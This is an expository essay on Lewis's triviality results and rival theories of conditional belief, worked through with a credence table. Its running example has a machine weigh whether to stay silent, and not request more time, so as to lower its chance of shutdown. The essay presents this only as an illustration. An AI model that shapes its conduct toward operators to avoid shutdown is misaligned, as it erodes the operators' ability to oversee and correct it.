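# Conditional beliefs about one's own counterfactual behaviour: Lewis's triviality results and the alternatives

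## What an agent believes about acts it may not take

A conditional belief is a belief about what holds, or would hold, if something else did. Anyone who deliberates relies on such beliefs, because choosing between two acts requires some view of what each would lead to, and the agent will perform at most one of them. Philosophers and logicians have argued for about a century over what these beliefs are. One natural answer is that they are ordinary beliefs in sentences that contain "if". On this view, an agent who is 85 per cent sure that B, supposing A, is 85 per cent sure that the sentence "if A, then B" is true. In 1976 the American philosopher David Lewis proved that the most obvious way of making this answer precise fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) calls the result remarkable.

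A machine that could ask its operators for more time to finish a task may believe, to some degree, "if I asked for more time, they would shut me down", and partly for that reason never ask. It is hard to say what that belief is about. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, met the same difficulty in 1929 with the example of a man who leaves a cake uneaten because he thinks it will make him ill. We think he is wrong. Before the event, the dispute is easy to describe, since he and we have different degrees of belief that he will fall ill given that he eats. Afterwards, everyone knows that he did not eat and was not ill. He still thinks he would have been ill and we still think he would not, yet, as Ramsey writes in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, "we both agree as to all the facts".

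Ramsey concluded that conditionals are neither true nor false, though people can accept or reject them for good or bad reasons. In 1968 the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued that conditionals can be true or false. On his account, "if A, then B" is true when B holds in a possible situation where A holds and as little else as possible is different from the actual situation. The man and his critics then do disagree about a fact, namely what happens in the most similar situation where he eats the cake.

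### A machine facing shutdown

A numerical example makes the rival accounts easier to compare. Suppose that operators test a machine in the evening, and the test predicts fairly reliably whether the machine will request more time the next morning. Overnight, they may schedule its shutdown based on the result. Let K be the claim that they have scheduled the shutdown, R the claim that the machine requests more time, and S the claim that the operators shut it down. The sign ¬ means "not". If K is true, the operators shut the machine down whatever it does. If K is false, they shut it down with probability 0.25 if it requests more time, and never if it doesn't. The machine knows all of this, but it doesn't know whether its shutdown is scheduled, and it hasn't yet decided whether to make the request.

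A possible world is a complete way things could be. Three yes-or-no questions matter here: whether a shutdown is scheduled, whether the machine asks, and whether it is shut down. These give eight combinations, but the set-up rules out three, leaving five possible worlds. Two are ruled out because a machine with a scheduled shutdown is always shut down, whether it asks or keeps silent. The third is ruled out because a machine that keeps silent is never shut down if no shutdown is scheduled.

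| World | Schedule | Request | Outcome | Credence | Credence after learning R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | R | S | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 2 | ¬K | R | S | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 3 | ¬K | R | ¬S | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 4 | K | ¬R | S | 0.12 | 0 |
| 5 | ¬K | ¬R | ¬S | 0.48 | 0 |

A credence is a degree of belief, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and P stands for the machine's credences taken together. A proposition is something true or false at each world, so one can identify it with the set of worlds where it is true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* does. R is the set of worlds 1, 2 and 3, and S is the set of worlds 1, 2 and 4. The credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in its worlds:

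P(R) = 0.32 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.40

P(S) = 0.32 + 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.46

In the same way P(K) = 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.44.

The claim that credences should add up like this needs an argument, and the usual one is about bets. Suppose an agent has credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, and bets accordingly. It will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent spends $105 to get back $100, a loss it could have foreseen. Some philosophers don't want to base a rule about belief on losing money. They argue instead that for any credences that break the rules of probability, there are others that are closer to the truth in every possible world.

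The conditional probability of B given A is the share of A's credence that falls on worlds where B is also true:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

For the machine, P(S|R) = 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85. The formula is undefined when P(A) is 0, because it would require dividing by zero.

Conditional probabilities also govern learning. According to the rule of conditionalization, an agent that learns exactly E should adopt its old P(B|E) as its new credence in any proposition B. To do this in the table, the agent sets the credence of every world where E is false to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. If the machine learns R, that it has made the request, the credences of worlds 4 and 5 fall to zero and the others are multiplied by 2.5. The last column shows the results. Worlds 1 and 2 now have a combined credence of 0.85. The second step preserves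 the ratios between the remaining credences, so world 1 is still sixteen times as likely as world 2. This seems right, because R is true in both worlds and gives no reason to favour either.

### Learning of an act and bringing it about

Whether 0.85 is the machine's credence that it would be shut down if it asked depends on what kind of supposing the "if" expresses. Schwarz (2018), in *Subjunctive conditional probability*, illustrates the difference with two thoughts about Shakespeare. If we suppose that Shakespeare didn't write *Hamlet*, we conclude that somebody else did, since the play exists. If we suppose that he hadn't written it, we conclude that most likely nobody would have. The same person can reasonably hold both thoughts at once, even though both begin from the same proposition about Shakespeare.

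Philosophers call the first kind of supposition indicative and the second subjunctive, after the grammatical moods that usually mark them. To suppose A indicatively is to ask what one would believe on learning that A is true. Subjunctive supposition concerns how things would be if A were made true, whether or not anyone found out. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson 2022) describes the imagined change as a "local miracle" or an ideal intervention. Conditional probability models the indicative kind well, at least where P(A) is above zero. Schwarz writes P(B//A) for the subjunctive kind, and there are several competing accounts of how to calculate it. A → B stands for the indicative conditional "if A is the case, B is the case", and A □→ B for the counterfactual "if A were the case, B would be the case".

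*A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski 2026) gives the example of Alice, who works in an office where the probability of a fire is 0.005. The alarm sounds in 98 per cent of fires and in 15 per cent of cases without one. If Alice supposes that she has learned that the alarm is sounding, her credence in a fire rises from 0.005 to 0.032. If she supposes that something set the alarm off regardless of what had happened before, her credence in a fire stays at 0.005, because setting off an alarm does not start fires. Her credence that people will evacuate the building is 0.98 on either supposition, because evacuation in this example depends only on the alarm.

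The machine's case is less tidy, because the shutdown depends on the request and also on the schedule, and the request is evidence about the schedule. Learning that it had asked would raise the machine's credence in K from 0.44 to 0.80, since the operators mostly schedule shutdowns for machines that the test marked as likely to ask. The figure of 0.85 is therefore an average with two ingredients:

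P(S|R) = P(K|R) × 1 + P(¬K|R) × 0.25 = 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85

The 0.25 measures an effect of the request, while the 0.80 concerns a decision that the operators made during the night, which the request reveals but nothing the machine does in the morning can change. An outside observer who wants to predict the machine's fate from the fact that it asked should use 0.85. A machine that wonders what difference asking would make has reason to hold the schedule fixed, whatever it is. A causal calculation that does this keeps P(K) at 0.44 and gives 0.58.

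Grammar is only a rough guide to what kind of supposition a speaker is making. Gebharter and colleagues mention the remark that if a royal flag had been flying, the King would have been at home in his castle. The remark is subjunctive, but nobody who accepts it thinks that raising the flag would bring the King home. Sentences with "will" are also hard to classify. Suppose I warn you, "If you go in you will get hurt." You stay out, the roof falls in, and I say, "If you had gone in you would have got hurt." The second remark sounds like a repetition of the first, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on indicative conditionals observes, so some theorists class "will" conditionals with the counterfactuals. The machine's "if I ask, they will shut me down" has the same ambiguity, so the distinction has to rest on the kind of supposing, not on the verb.

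The word "counterfactual" can mislead too, since the "if" clause of such a conditional need not be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives an argument about the Americas before Columbus. If there had been intensive farming, it would have changed the environment in specific ways, and we find exactly those changes in many watersheds. Here the counterfactual helps show that its "if" clause is true. The machine, which has credence 0.40 that it will ask, can likewise consider what would happen if it asked, without assuming that it won't.

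### What an account of these beliefs has to do

Four requirements follow from how agents use conditional beliefs, and it is not obvious that any single account can meet them all.

An account should supply a number for acts that the agent doesn't take. This rules out the reading of "if" in elementary logic textbooks, where "if A, then B" is true unless A is true and B is false. On that reading the machine should be 0.94 confident in "if I ask, they will shut me down", since only world 3 makes it false. It should also be 0.66 confident in "if I ask, they will not shut me down", since that is true in worlds 3, 4 and 5. Most of each figure comes from the worlds where the machine says nothing. The distortion grows as the act becomes less likely. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that Sue won't get a job offer, and who thinks it only 10 per cent likely that she would decline one, would on this reading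 have to be 91 per cent confident that if Sue gets an offer she will decline it.

Conditional probability does much better here, because it ignores the worlds where the act doesn't occur. If the machine became 99 per cent sure of staying silent, and its credences in worlds 1, 2 and 3 shrank in proportion, P(S|R) would still be 0.85. But if it became certain of staying silent, P(S|R) would be undefined. Ramsey noticed this too, and wrote that the question "if p, then q?" loses its meaning for someone certain that p is false, except as a question about what follows from laws or hypotheses. Ordinary speech partly supports him. "Bob never danced. If Bob danced, Leland danced" sounds odd, but "Bob never danced. If Bob had danced, Leland would have danced" sounds fine. An agent that has firmly ruled out an act can still have a view of what the act would have led to, and may have ruled it out because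 of that view.

The account must also hold after the machine learns something new. Suppose the machine reads the schedule and finds it empty. Conditionalization removes worlds 1 and 4, and the new conditional probability of S given R is 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25, as it should be. Recalculating the ratio from the new credences is enough to get this number. But if the conditional "if R, then S" is a proposition, it has its own credence, which learning changes by the same zeroing and rescaling as every other credence. Nothing so far guarantees that the result will equal the new ratio. A rule that equates the two must hold both before and after the machine reads the schedule, whatever the schedule contains.

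An account of conditional beliefs should also cover the larger beliefs that contain them. The machine may think it likely that either the shutdown is already on the schedule or, if it asked, the operators would let it carry on. It may also deny a conditional, or use one as the "if" clause of another. Allan Gibbard gives an example of the last kind, about a glass that someone had been holding a foot above the floor: "If it broke if it was dropped, it was fragile." People understand this easily. If conditionals are propositions, such combinations need no further explanation, because "not", "and" and "or" are operations on sets of worlds. A ratio of two credences isn't a set of worlds, so these operations don't apply to it. This requirement is therefore a reason to treat the conditional as a proposition, although doing so makes learning hard to handle. The textbook reading of "if" does yield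 a proposition, but a poor one for this purpose. On that reading, denying "if I ask, they will shut me down" means asserting that the machine will ask and will stay on, a claim with credence 0.06.

Finally, the beliefs have to guide choice. Suppose that the machine prefers to keep running but could also make some use of the extra time. It has to weigh the benefit of asking against the risk. By conditional probability, the risk of shutdown is 0.85 if it asks and 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20 if it doesn't, a difference of 0.65. But asking adds only 0.25 to the risk if the shutdown isn't on the schedule, and nothing if it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* discusses a parallel case, in which two players think exactly alike and cannot influence each other, and calls cooperation there "auspicious but not efficacious". Each player's cooperation is a good sign that the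 other will cooperate, but does not bring it about. The machine's silence is partly a good sign about the schedule and partly a means of lowering the risk.

Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether a rational agent should discount the auspicious part, mostly in discussions of Newcomb's problem, in which someone chooses between boxes whose contents depend on an earlier prediction of the choice. According to Eva and colleagues, evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about which kind of supposition an agent should use to evaluate its options. An account of conditional belief need not settle that dispute in advance, but it must make clear which kind of supposition its number is based on, because a machine that weighed the value of extra time against a risk of 0.65 could stay silent when one that used a risk of 0.25 or less would ask.

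## Lewis's triviality results

### From Ramsey's test to an equation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the modern work on conditionals goes back to Ramsey's footnote to his remarks about the uneaten cake. He wrote that when two people argue over "if p, will q?" and neither is sure about p, they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis. Philosophers call this the Ramsey test. One judges "if A, then B" by supposing A and then judging B. Ramsey's wording covers only people in doubt about A. In 1968 Stalnaker extended the test to people who already think A is false, and who must first adjust their other beliefs to make them consistent with A.

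It takes two steps to get from the test to an equation. An agent that supposes A as if it had learned A will, by conditionalization, have credence P(B|A) in B, so that should be its confidence in "if A, then B". The other step is to treat this confidence as a credence that something is true. If the conditional is a proposition, A → B, then the agent has a credence in it like any other, and

P(A → B) = P(B|A), whenever P(A) is above 0.

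*Probability and Conditionals* (Stalnaker 1970) introduced conditional propositions as propositions whose probability equals the conditional probability of the consequent given the antecedent. The claim that this equation holds for every rational credence function is known as Stalnaker's Thesis, and Stalnaker later withdrew his support for it.

The Thesis seems obvious in simple cases. *A Misleading Triviality Argument in the Theory of Conditionals* (Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz, 2024) gives examples about a card drawn from an ordinary pack. The probability of "if it is a spade, it is an ace" is surely 1/13, and that of "if it is an ace, it is a spade" is 1/4. Experiments support the Thesis less uniformly. *Triviality Results, Conditional Probability, and Restrictor Conditionals* (Vandenburgh, 2020) cites a 2003 experiment in which about half the participants judged conditionals by the conditional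 probability, while more than 40 per cent used the probability that both parts are true. For the machine's "if I ask, they will shut me down", those two methods give 0.85 and 0.34.

Ernest Adams had made a more cautious claim in 1965. According to Adams's Thesis, the assertability of "if A, then B", meaning how appropriate it is for a speaker to say it, is measured by P(B|A). Adams applied this only to conditionals whose parts contain no further "if", and it doesn't require conditionals to be true or false. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, regards Adams's claim as well established and calls Stalnaker's equation the "nicest explanation" of it. People normally assert things to the extent that they think them true, so if the probability that a conditional is true were P(B|A), its assertability would be too. Lewis's proofs are directed against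 this explanation. He continued to accept Adams's claim, and in a postscript to his 1976 paper he combined it with the textbook reading of "if". Combining them gives the machine's conditional a 0.94 probability of being true but an assertability of only 0.85.

### The proof of 1976

Lewis (1976), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, considered a class of credence functions that is closed under conditionalization, which means that if P belongs to the class and gives E positive credence, the function that results from learning E also belongs to it. The credence functions a rational agent could have seem to form such a class, since learning by the correct rule shouldn't make anyone irrational. Suppose that A → B is the same proposition throughout the class, and that the Thesis holds for every function in it. Take any P in the class that gives positive credence to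 both "A and B" and "A and not B". Boylan and Mandelkern set out the steps in *Triviality and Tenability*.

1. P(A → B) = P(A → B|B) × P(B) + P(A → B|¬B) × P(¬B). This is the law of total probability, which divides a proposition into the part where B is true and the part where B is false.
2. P(A → B|B) = 1. The left side is the credence that an agent would have in A → B after learning B. The agent's new credence function is in the class, so by the Thesis this credence equals its new conditional probability of B given A. That is 1, because the agent is now certain of B.
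3. P(A → B|¬B) = 0. An agent that has learned ¬B gives B no credence on the supposition of A or on any other.
4. P(A → B) = 1 × P(B) + 0 × P(¬B) = P(B).
5. P(B|A) = P(B), by applying the Thesis to P itself.

The last line means that A is irrelevant to B. Since the only condition on A and B was that A leaves B open, almost nothing could be evidence for anything else. Boylan and Mandelkern's example is "If the car crashes, the airbag will go off." Most drivers are confident of this conditional and also confident that the airbag will not go off, but the proof requires their credence in the conditional to equal their credence that the airbag will go off.

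The machine's credences meet the condition, with 0.34 on asking and being shut down and 0.06 on asking and staying on. Step 5 then requires P(S|R) = P(S), but P(S|R) is 0.85 and P(S) is 0.46. The five worlds show how the conditional went wrong. If the machine learns S, worlds 1, 2 and 4 remain, and the operators shut it down in every remaining world in which it asks. The new conditional probability is 1, so R → S must be true in all three worlds. If it learns ¬S instead, worlds 3 and 5 remain, and R → S must be false in both. R → S is therefore true in exactly the worlds where S is true, which makes "If I ask, they will shut me down" the same proposition as "they will shut me down".

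The name "triviality result" comes from Lewis's proviso that the result holds "except in a trivial case". To see which cases are trivial, suppose an agent gives positive credence to three incompatible alternatives, C, D and E. Let A be "C or D" and let B be C. Then P(B|A) is P(C) divided by P(C) + P(D). Because E has positive credence, that sum is less than 1, so P(B|A) is greater than P(B), and step 5 fails. The Thesis can therefore hold throughout a closed class only if no function in the class gives positive credence to more than two incompatible alternatives. An agent that considered only two possibilities, that a coin has landed heads or that it has landed tails, would meet this condition. An agent that is unsure both what it will do and what will result gives positive credence to at least three alternatives, unless it believes that the act settles the outcome.

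### Conditional probabilities that no proposition has

Lewis's proof depends on comparing what an agent believes before and after it learns something, but in 1989 Alan Hájek showed that a single credence function can be enough to refute the Thesis. *The Fall of Adams Thesis* (Hájek 2012) restates his result that any credence function with only finitely many values has more distinct conditional probabilities than distinct probabilities of conditionals. Some conditional probability therefore doesn't equal the probability of any proposition.

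In a model with three equally likely worlds, a, b and c, a proposition is a set of worlds, so its probability can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The conditional probability of a, given "a or b", is 1/2. No proposition in the model has that probability, so none can be the conditional "if a or b, then a" if a conditional's probability must equal the corresponding conditional probability.

The machine's model has the same gap. Its five credences are 0.32, 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.48. These are all multiples of 0.02, so any sum of them is too, and none of the 32 sets of worlds can have a credence of 0.85. The closest is the set of worlds 1, 3 and 5, at 0.86. That set would make a very strange conditional, because it includes world 3, where the machine asks and stays on, and leaves out world 2, where it asks and the operators shut it down.

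The equation can hold, within limits, if the model has more than five worlds. *Revisiting the Conditional Construal of Conditional Probability* (Węgrecki and Wroński 2023) proves that any finite model can be enlarged into another finite model in which the equation holds for all the original propositions, with a limit on how deeply conditionals may be nested. For the machine's single conditional, R → S, the enlargement splits worlds 4 and 5 into two copies each and puts 85 per cent of each world's credence on the copy where R → S is true. R → S is also true in worlds 1 and 2 and false in world 3, so its credence is now 0.34 + 0.102 + 0.408 = 0.85.

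So Hájek's counting argument doesn't show that the machine can't have a proposition for this one conditional. But his result also applies to the enlarged model, which contains new propositions, and some of their conditional probabilities will again match no proposition's probability. More seriously, the problem about learning returns, because the split was made to fit one state of belief. Suppose the machine reads the schedule and finds it empty. Its credence in R → S becomes 0.428 / 0.56, about 0.76, but the conditional probability is now 0.25.

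### Restricted and uncertain evidence

Lewis returned to the subject in 1986 because he thought two objections to his proof were fair. One concerns what an agent can learn. In steps 2 and 3, the agent learns B on one occasion and ¬B on another. Conditionalization applies to all the evidence the agent gains on an occasion, which is usually specific, and if B is specific then ¬B is not. Perhaps nobody's total evidence could be that a certain detailed report is false. In that case the class of rational credence functions need not be closed under learning ¬B.

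Lewis accepted this and weakened his assumption to cover only the most specific things that a given agent could learn at a given time. Exactly one of these is true, and there are finitely many because the agent's powers of discrimination are limited. The proof still works. Suppose the two things the machine might learn from reading the schedule are K and ¬K, and consider the conditional "if I ask, my shutdown is on the schedule". After the machine reads the schedule, the Thesis requires its credence in the conditional to be 1 if it found K and 0 if it found ¬K. Its credence before reading must therefore be P(K), which is 0.44. But the Thesis also requires that earlier credence to be P(K|R), which is 0.80.

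Reading the schedule causes similar trouble for the conditional about shutdown itself. If the machine finds K, the conditional probability of S given R becomes 1, and if it finds ¬K it becomes 0.25. A proposition that is going to match these numbers after the reading must have the following credence before it:

P(R → S) = 0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × 0.25 = 0.58

This is the causal figure again. The conditional probability is 0.85 because it gives the same two numbers weights of 0.80 and 0.20. An agent's present credence in a proposition has to be an average of the agent's possible later credences in it, weighted by how likely the agent now thinks each discovery is. If the act is evidence about what the agent would discover, a conditional probability needs different weights.

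Boylan and Mandelkern describe a case in which people feel drawn to both ways of weighting. A fair coin decides which of two urns David draws a marble from. One holds eight red and two black marbles, all with a white spot. The other holds two red and eight black marbles, none with a spot. How confident should we be that if David picks a red marble, it will be spotted? Eight of the ten red marbles are spotted, so 0.8 seems right. But the conditional seems certain to be true if he draws from the first urn and certain to be false if he draws from the second, which suggests 0.5. Boylan and Mandelkern argue that the lower answer isn't a mistake. If they are right, the Thesis can fail as an account of ordinary judgement even when nobody learns anything.

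Lewis also answered the objection that a reasonable person never conditionalizes fully, because doing so gives zero credence to the possibility of having misread the evidence, and no later conditionalization can raise a credence from zero. Lewis thought that an ideally rational agent would still conditionalize, because it never misreads its evidence. If it kept some credence for the possibility that it had, anyone could take its money by selling it insurance against a mistake it never makes. He agreed that people who do make such mistakes should be more careful, and for them he used a rule proposed by the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Under Jeffrey's rule, experience raises the credence in some proposition C to a value below 1 and leaves every credence conditional on C or on ¬C unchanged.

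Suppose the machine glimpses the schedule in poor light. If its credence in K rises, the rule changes its credence in any other proposition by a fixed multiple of the increase, so a graph of that credence against P(K) is a straight line. A conditional probability is a ratio of two changing credences, and its graph is generally a curve. As P(K) rises in equal steps from 0.44 to 0.58 to 0.72, P(K|R) rises from 0.80 to about 0.875 to about 0.929. The first step adds 0.075 and the second 0.054, so no fixed proposition's credence can equal P(K|R) at all three points. Lewis proved that the line and the curve can't agree over a range of values when A is possible both given C and given ¬C, but more likely given one than the other. The proof applies to the machine because its probability of asking is 0.73 given K and 0.14 given ¬K.

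### Other rules for learning, and a reply

As Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz present it, Hájek's 2011 proof applies to any learning rule that is bold and moderate. A rule is bold if it makes the agent certain of what it has learned. A rule is moderate if, when the agent learns U, no proposition that entails U drops from positive credence to zero. Conditionalization has both properties. According to Hájek, so do several rivals, such as imaging, which moves each world's probability to the nearest world or worlds where the new information is true.

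The machine again illustrates the general case. Suppose that P(R → S) = 0.85, as the Thesis requires. The credence that the machine asks and the operators shut it down is only 0.34, so at least 0.51 of the credence in R → S must lie in cases where this does not happen. Now suppose the machine learns only that it will not both ask and be shut down. By moderation, the part of R → S in the remaining cases keeps some credence. World 3, in which the machine asks and stays on, also keeps some credence, so the machine still regards asking as possible. By boldness, the conditional probability of shutdown given asking is now 0, yet the machine still has positive credence in "if I ask, they will shut me down". If it learned by conditionalization, that credence is at least 0.51 / 0.66, or about 0.77.

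Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz accept the derivation but reject the update it uses. They say that anyone who thinks A is possible and B is not must give "if A, then B" zero credence, and that an update that breaks this principle can't be rational. Their example is a fair die and the conditional "if it is even, it is a six", which starts at 1/3. Two agents, Bob and Alice, learn that the die has not landed on six. Bob treats the conditional as one more proposition and conditionalizes, which leaves him with credence 0.20 in it. Alice first updates her beliefs about the die, so that each remaining number has probability 1/5. She then works out her beliefs about conditionals afresh and gives this one 0.

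A bookmaker can exploit Bob. A bet on the conditional wins on a six, loses on a two or a four, and is called off on an odd number, with the stake returned. Bob will pay $0.40 for a bet that pays $1 if the number is even, and $0.20 each for four bets on the conditional. If the number is odd, he loses his $0.40. If it is a two or a four, he gains $0.60 on the first bet and loses $0.80 on the other four. A six is impossible, so he loses money whatever happens. Alice won't buy the conditional bets, so the bookmaker can't exploit her this way.

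Alice's beliefs are clearly better than Bob's, but it is less clear that they help the Thesis in the form that Lewis and Hájek attack. The betting rules already favour conditional probability, because the fair price of a bet that is called off when A is false is P(B|A). A bet on the truth of an ordinary proposition would also be settled when the die lands on an odd number. The principle used against Bob also leads to a triviality result of its own, which the philosopher Richard Bradley proved and Boylan and Mandelkern reproduce. If every reasonable credence function obeys the principle, and an agent could reasonably become certain of any consistent proposition, then either A entails B or "if A, then B" entails B. The machine's asking doesn't entail its shutdown, so "if I ask, they will shut me down" would have to be false in every world where the machine stays on, including those where it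 stays on because it kept silent. Alice avoids this because she chooses a new model after learning about the die, and the conditional need not pick out the same set of possibilities in it as before. Lewis said in 1986 that his arguments leave such views "unscathed".

### Which premise to give up

Nobody disputes the arithmetic, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the assumptions behind it.

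- *A conditional is a proposition, true or false at each world.* Adams denied this, and so does the British philosopher Dorothy Edgington. Ciardelli and Ommundsen, in *Probabilities of conditionals*, defend a version of Adams's view on which the probability of a conditional is a probability under a supposition. Other theorists let a conditional lack a truth value when its "if" clause is false, though Schwarz argues that this gives wrong predictions for some compound sentences.
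- *It is the same proposition whatever the agent believes.* The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave this up in 1976, and Boylan and Mandelkern develop the idea by tying the proposition that a conditional expresses to the evidence of whoever is judging it.
- *The law of total probability applies to conditionals.* Vandenburgh rejects step 1 of Lewis's proof. For sets of worlds the law follows from the axioms of probability, so this amounts to denying that a conditional is a set of worlds.
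- *Rational credences are closed under conditionalization, or under some similar rule.* Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz deny this where conditionals are among the things believed. Anthony Appiah objected to the premise on the ground that conditionalizing produces overconfident credences, but he rejected the Thesis too, for other reasons.
- *The Thesis is binding on every rational credence function.* Lewis gave up this premise, as Stalnaker had. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, replies that Lewis's argument assumes too demanding an idea of what makes a constraint on credences a rational requirement, and one that Lewis himself later dropped in other contexts.

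Giving up closure under conditionalization is a problem for an agent that learns. If the machine read its own schedule and updated its credences by the standard rule, the resulting credences might not be rational. Hájek's 1989 argument would also still apply, because it doesn't involve learning.

The proofs all allow the machine to have the conditional credence itself. It can keep its table of worlds, calculate that P(S|R) is 0.85, and recalculate it whenever it learns something, getting 1 if its shutdown is on the schedule and 0.25 if the schedule is empty. But it can't add a column for "if I ask, they will shut me down", permanently mark each world true or false in that column, and expect the total credence of the worlds marked true to equal P(S|R) after everything it might learn. However finely it divides the worlds, some possible piece of evidence will make the two numbers differ.

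## Ways to keep conditional beliefs after Lewis

Lewis's proof leaves it unclear what the machine is 85 per cent sure of when it thinks "if I ask, they will shut me down". Some philosophers answer that the conditional expresses no proposition, and that the machine is just 85 per cent sure of being shut down on the supposition that it asks. Others let the proposition change with the evidence, replace possible worlds with sequences of worlds, or give conditionals values between true and false. All these proposals can give the figure of 0.85, but they differ about what happens when the machine learns something, and about conditionals that contain other conditionals, such as "if they would shut me down if I asked, then my shutdown is on the schedule".

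### Supposing without a proposition

Adams and Edgington hold that judging a conditional means judging its consequent on the supposition of its antecedent, not judging a further proposition. Learning causes no trouble on this view, because the machine can always recalculate P(S|R) from its table.

Nesting does cause trouble. The machine can't suppose that they would shut it down if it asked, because on this view there is nothing to suppose. *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context* (Bacon 2014) gives an example against dismissing such sentences as too rare for a theory to cover. "If it is brittle it is not a suitable material" is an ordinary conditional. But a brittle thing is roughly one that breaks without deforming if someone puts it under stress, so spelling out the word puts a conditional inside the "if" clause. It would be odd if a theory of belief applied to the short version and not to the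 long one.

Linguists have a different reason to think that the Thesis needs no conditional proposition. Lewis suggested in 1975 that in a sentence with "usually", the "if" clause restricts the cases that "usually" covers, and the linguist Angelika Kratzer extended the idea to words like "must" and "probably". Schwarz favours such an account in *Counterexamples to Stalnaker's Thesis*. When the machine thinks "it is 85 per cent likely that if I ask, they will shut me down", the "if" clause restricts "85 per cent likely" to worlds 1, 2 and 3. Those worlds have a total credence of 0.40, and S is true in 0.34 of it, so the thought is correct, although no proposition in it has a credence of 0.85.

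Charlow (2015), in *Triviality For Restrictor Conditionals*, argues that triviality is a problem for this "restrictor" view, though many linguists have concluded otherwise. "If my keys aren't in my coat, they are on the table" contains no word for the "if" clause to restrict, so Kratzer supplies an unspoken "must". The conditional then expresses an ordinary proposition about what the relevant information requires, and people can have credences in it. Charlow makes two assumptions about anyone who still thinks A possible. If they are certain of C, they should be certain of "if A, then C", and if they are certain that C is false, they should give the conditional zero credence. Together with conditionalization, these assumptions yield steps 2 and 3 of Lewis's proof without the Thesis. The machine's credence in "if I ask, they will shut me down" is then P(S), which is 0.46.

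Against those who never accepted the Thesis and say that the credence of a bare conditional doesn't matter, Charlow argues that the Thesis still holds in many particular cases. Suppose that A together with "if A, then C" amounts to A together with C, and that learning A wouldn't change one's credence in the conditional. That credence must then equal P(C|A). If it also equals P(C), A is again irrelevant to C. For example, learning that the gardener is innocent doesn't usually change how much we believe "if the gardener is innocent, the butler is guilty", but it should make us more suspicious of the butler.

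Defenders of the restrictor view can still reject conditionalization for claims about what must be so. In a fair lottery with three tickets, someone who hasn't heard the result gives no credence to "ticket one must have won". Once they hear that ticket one won, they become certain that it must have won, but conditionalization never raises a credence from zero. Defenders can also say that "must" expresses a different proposition once the information has changed. Charlow admits that he has no decisive answer to this appeal to context. He argues that the restrictor view still has no special exemption, because everyone who takes conditionals to be propositions can make the same moves.

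Lewis had tried something similar in a textbook that he began in 1969 and abandoned. He gave "if A, then C" its truth conditions from elementary logic, where it is false only when A is true and C is false, and added a presupposition that A is true. He then defined a new measure that covers only the worlds where a sentence's presupposition holds. The machine's conditional is true in every world except world 3, but its presupposition holds only in worlds 1, 2 and 3, so its new measure is 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85.

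In *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals*, Schwarz argues that Lewis's later proof does not refute this proposal. The proof assumes the rules of probability, which the new measure violates. Given S, the conditional has measure 1, so by the multiplication rule "they will shut me down, and if I ask, they will shut me down" should have measure 0.46. But if the whole sentence inherits the presupposition that the machine asks, its measure is 0.85.

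The proposal lacks a general rule for the presuppositions of compound sentences. "If I ask, they will shut me down, and if I don't, they won't" combines two presuppositions that can't both be true. Schwarz suggests they might cancel out, which would make the sentence true in worlds 1, 2 and 5 and give it a probability of 0.82. For "if A, then if B, C", he prefers to let both presuppositions apply, so that the measure is P(C|A and B). He suspects that Lewis gave up partly because such rules are hard to find. A machine could easily store and update these beliefs, since it would need only its table of worlds, but it would often have no rule for nesting them.

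### A meaning that changes with the evidence

Bacon keeps conditional propositions but lets the same sentence express different ones. He borrows an example from Edgington in which a car drives along a straight road until it runs out of fuel. Alice and Bob know that it went no more than 100 miles and think every distance up to that limit equally likely. Alice then checks the last 30 of those miles and doesn't find the car. If we count in whole miles, Bob has 50 possibilities in which the car went at least 50 miles, and Alice has 20. It is therefore natural for Bob to be 1/50 confident, and Alice 1/20, that if the car went at least 50 miles, it went exactly 60.

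The two answers can't be credences in the same proposition. Bob is 70 per cent sure that the car stopped within the first 70 miles. If learning this would raise his credence in the proposition to 1/20, his credence now must be at least 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035, which is more than 1/50. Bacon concludes that Alice and Bob are judging different propositions. If →<sub>E</sub> stands for the conditional that people express when E is the relevant evidence, his replacement for the Thesis is:

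P(A →<sub>E</sub> B) = P(B|A), for an agent whose total evidence is E.

This doesn't settle how confident an agent with other evidence should be in the same proposition. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone flipped a fair coin, and Alice will hear about the flip if and only if it landed tails. If she hears nothing, she can truly say "if they flipped it, it landed heads". Bob knows all this, so he should be 95 per cent confident that the sentence would be true if Alice said it, since only a flip that landed tails would make it false. But his own conditional probability that the coin landed heads, given that it was flipped, is still 0.5.

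For the machine, "if I ask, they will shut me down" expresses one proposition before it reads its schedule and another afterwards. The first has credence 0.85 before the reading, and if the schedule is empty, the second has credence 0.25 after it. Both figures are right, and the machine has conditionalized throughout. But it couldn't just store the sentence with a number and update the number, because the sentence expresses a different proposition after the reading. It would have to record the evidence too, or go back to the table of worlds each time.

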